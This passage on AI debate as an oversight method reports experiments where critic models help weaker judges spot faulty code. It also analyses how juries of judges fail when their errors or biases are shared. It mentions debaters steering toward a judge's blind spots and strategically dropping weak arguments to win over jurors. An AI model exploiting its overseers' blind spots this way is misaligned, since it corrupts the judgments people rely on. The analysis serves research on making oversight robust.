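In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues had a model solve a coding or logic problem and a critic agree or disagree with the solution in a single message. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers tried five pairs of stronger and weaker models and compared debate with a version in which only the solver spoke.

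With three of the pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 14.0 to 15.7 points on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. With the other two, the critic made no reliable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Without the rebuttals, the three judges that improved still gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

In one problem, a program had to build a tree, a branching network of points, whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The judge first accepted a faulty solution after trying the supplied examples. The critic then pointed out that a three-point tree can't have a total below 5, but the program accepted a total of 3. The judge checked this and changed its verdict. In another problem, a critic correctly said that a program failed for an input of zero, but a weaker judge wrongly concluded that the code had a safeguard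 and dismissed the objection.

These results favour a short debate built around one checkable objection. But one counterexample is enough to show that a program is wrong, whereas the case for a bypass can still hold if one of its arguments fails. The experiment also didn't vary the number of objections in the first message, and it measured verdicts without using them for training. People may not respond the same way either, since people and weaker models reacted very differently in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

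### Votes and shared errors

Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several judges might be better than a single judge. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes juries as a partial remedy for debaters who steer towards a judge's blind spots. Juries help when jurors make different mistakes, but voting can amplify a bias the jurors share.

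The arithmetic is the same in both directions:

| Chance that each juror is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

Suppose jurors tend to average, so that each has a 40% chance of deciding for A when A gives all four arguments and a 60% chance when A gives only the strong one. Dropping the weak arguments then raises A's chance of winning from 40% to 60% with one juror, and from 25% to 75% with eleven. The larger jury gives A a stronger incentive to leave out its weak arguments, and doesn't cancel the jurors' tendency to average.

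Even without a common bias, jurors who err on the same debates add little. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives the variance of a panel's error as

$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{K}\,[1+(K-1)\bar\rho],$$

where $K$ is the number of judges, $\epsilon$ is each judge's error rate and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. By this formula, nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.44 are worth about two independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a loss of that size in panels of language models. In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%.

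Weighting votes by confidence slightly improved the human groups' verdicts, but it wouldn't help here if jurors who average the strength of a side's arguments are as confident as the rest. A mixed jury might help, because if six of eleven jurors judge each side by its strongest argument, A wins even when it presents all four of its arguments, however the other five vote. A designer could find such jurors by testing candidate jurors on practice debates made from arguments of known strength, including some in which the better side also has weak arguments.
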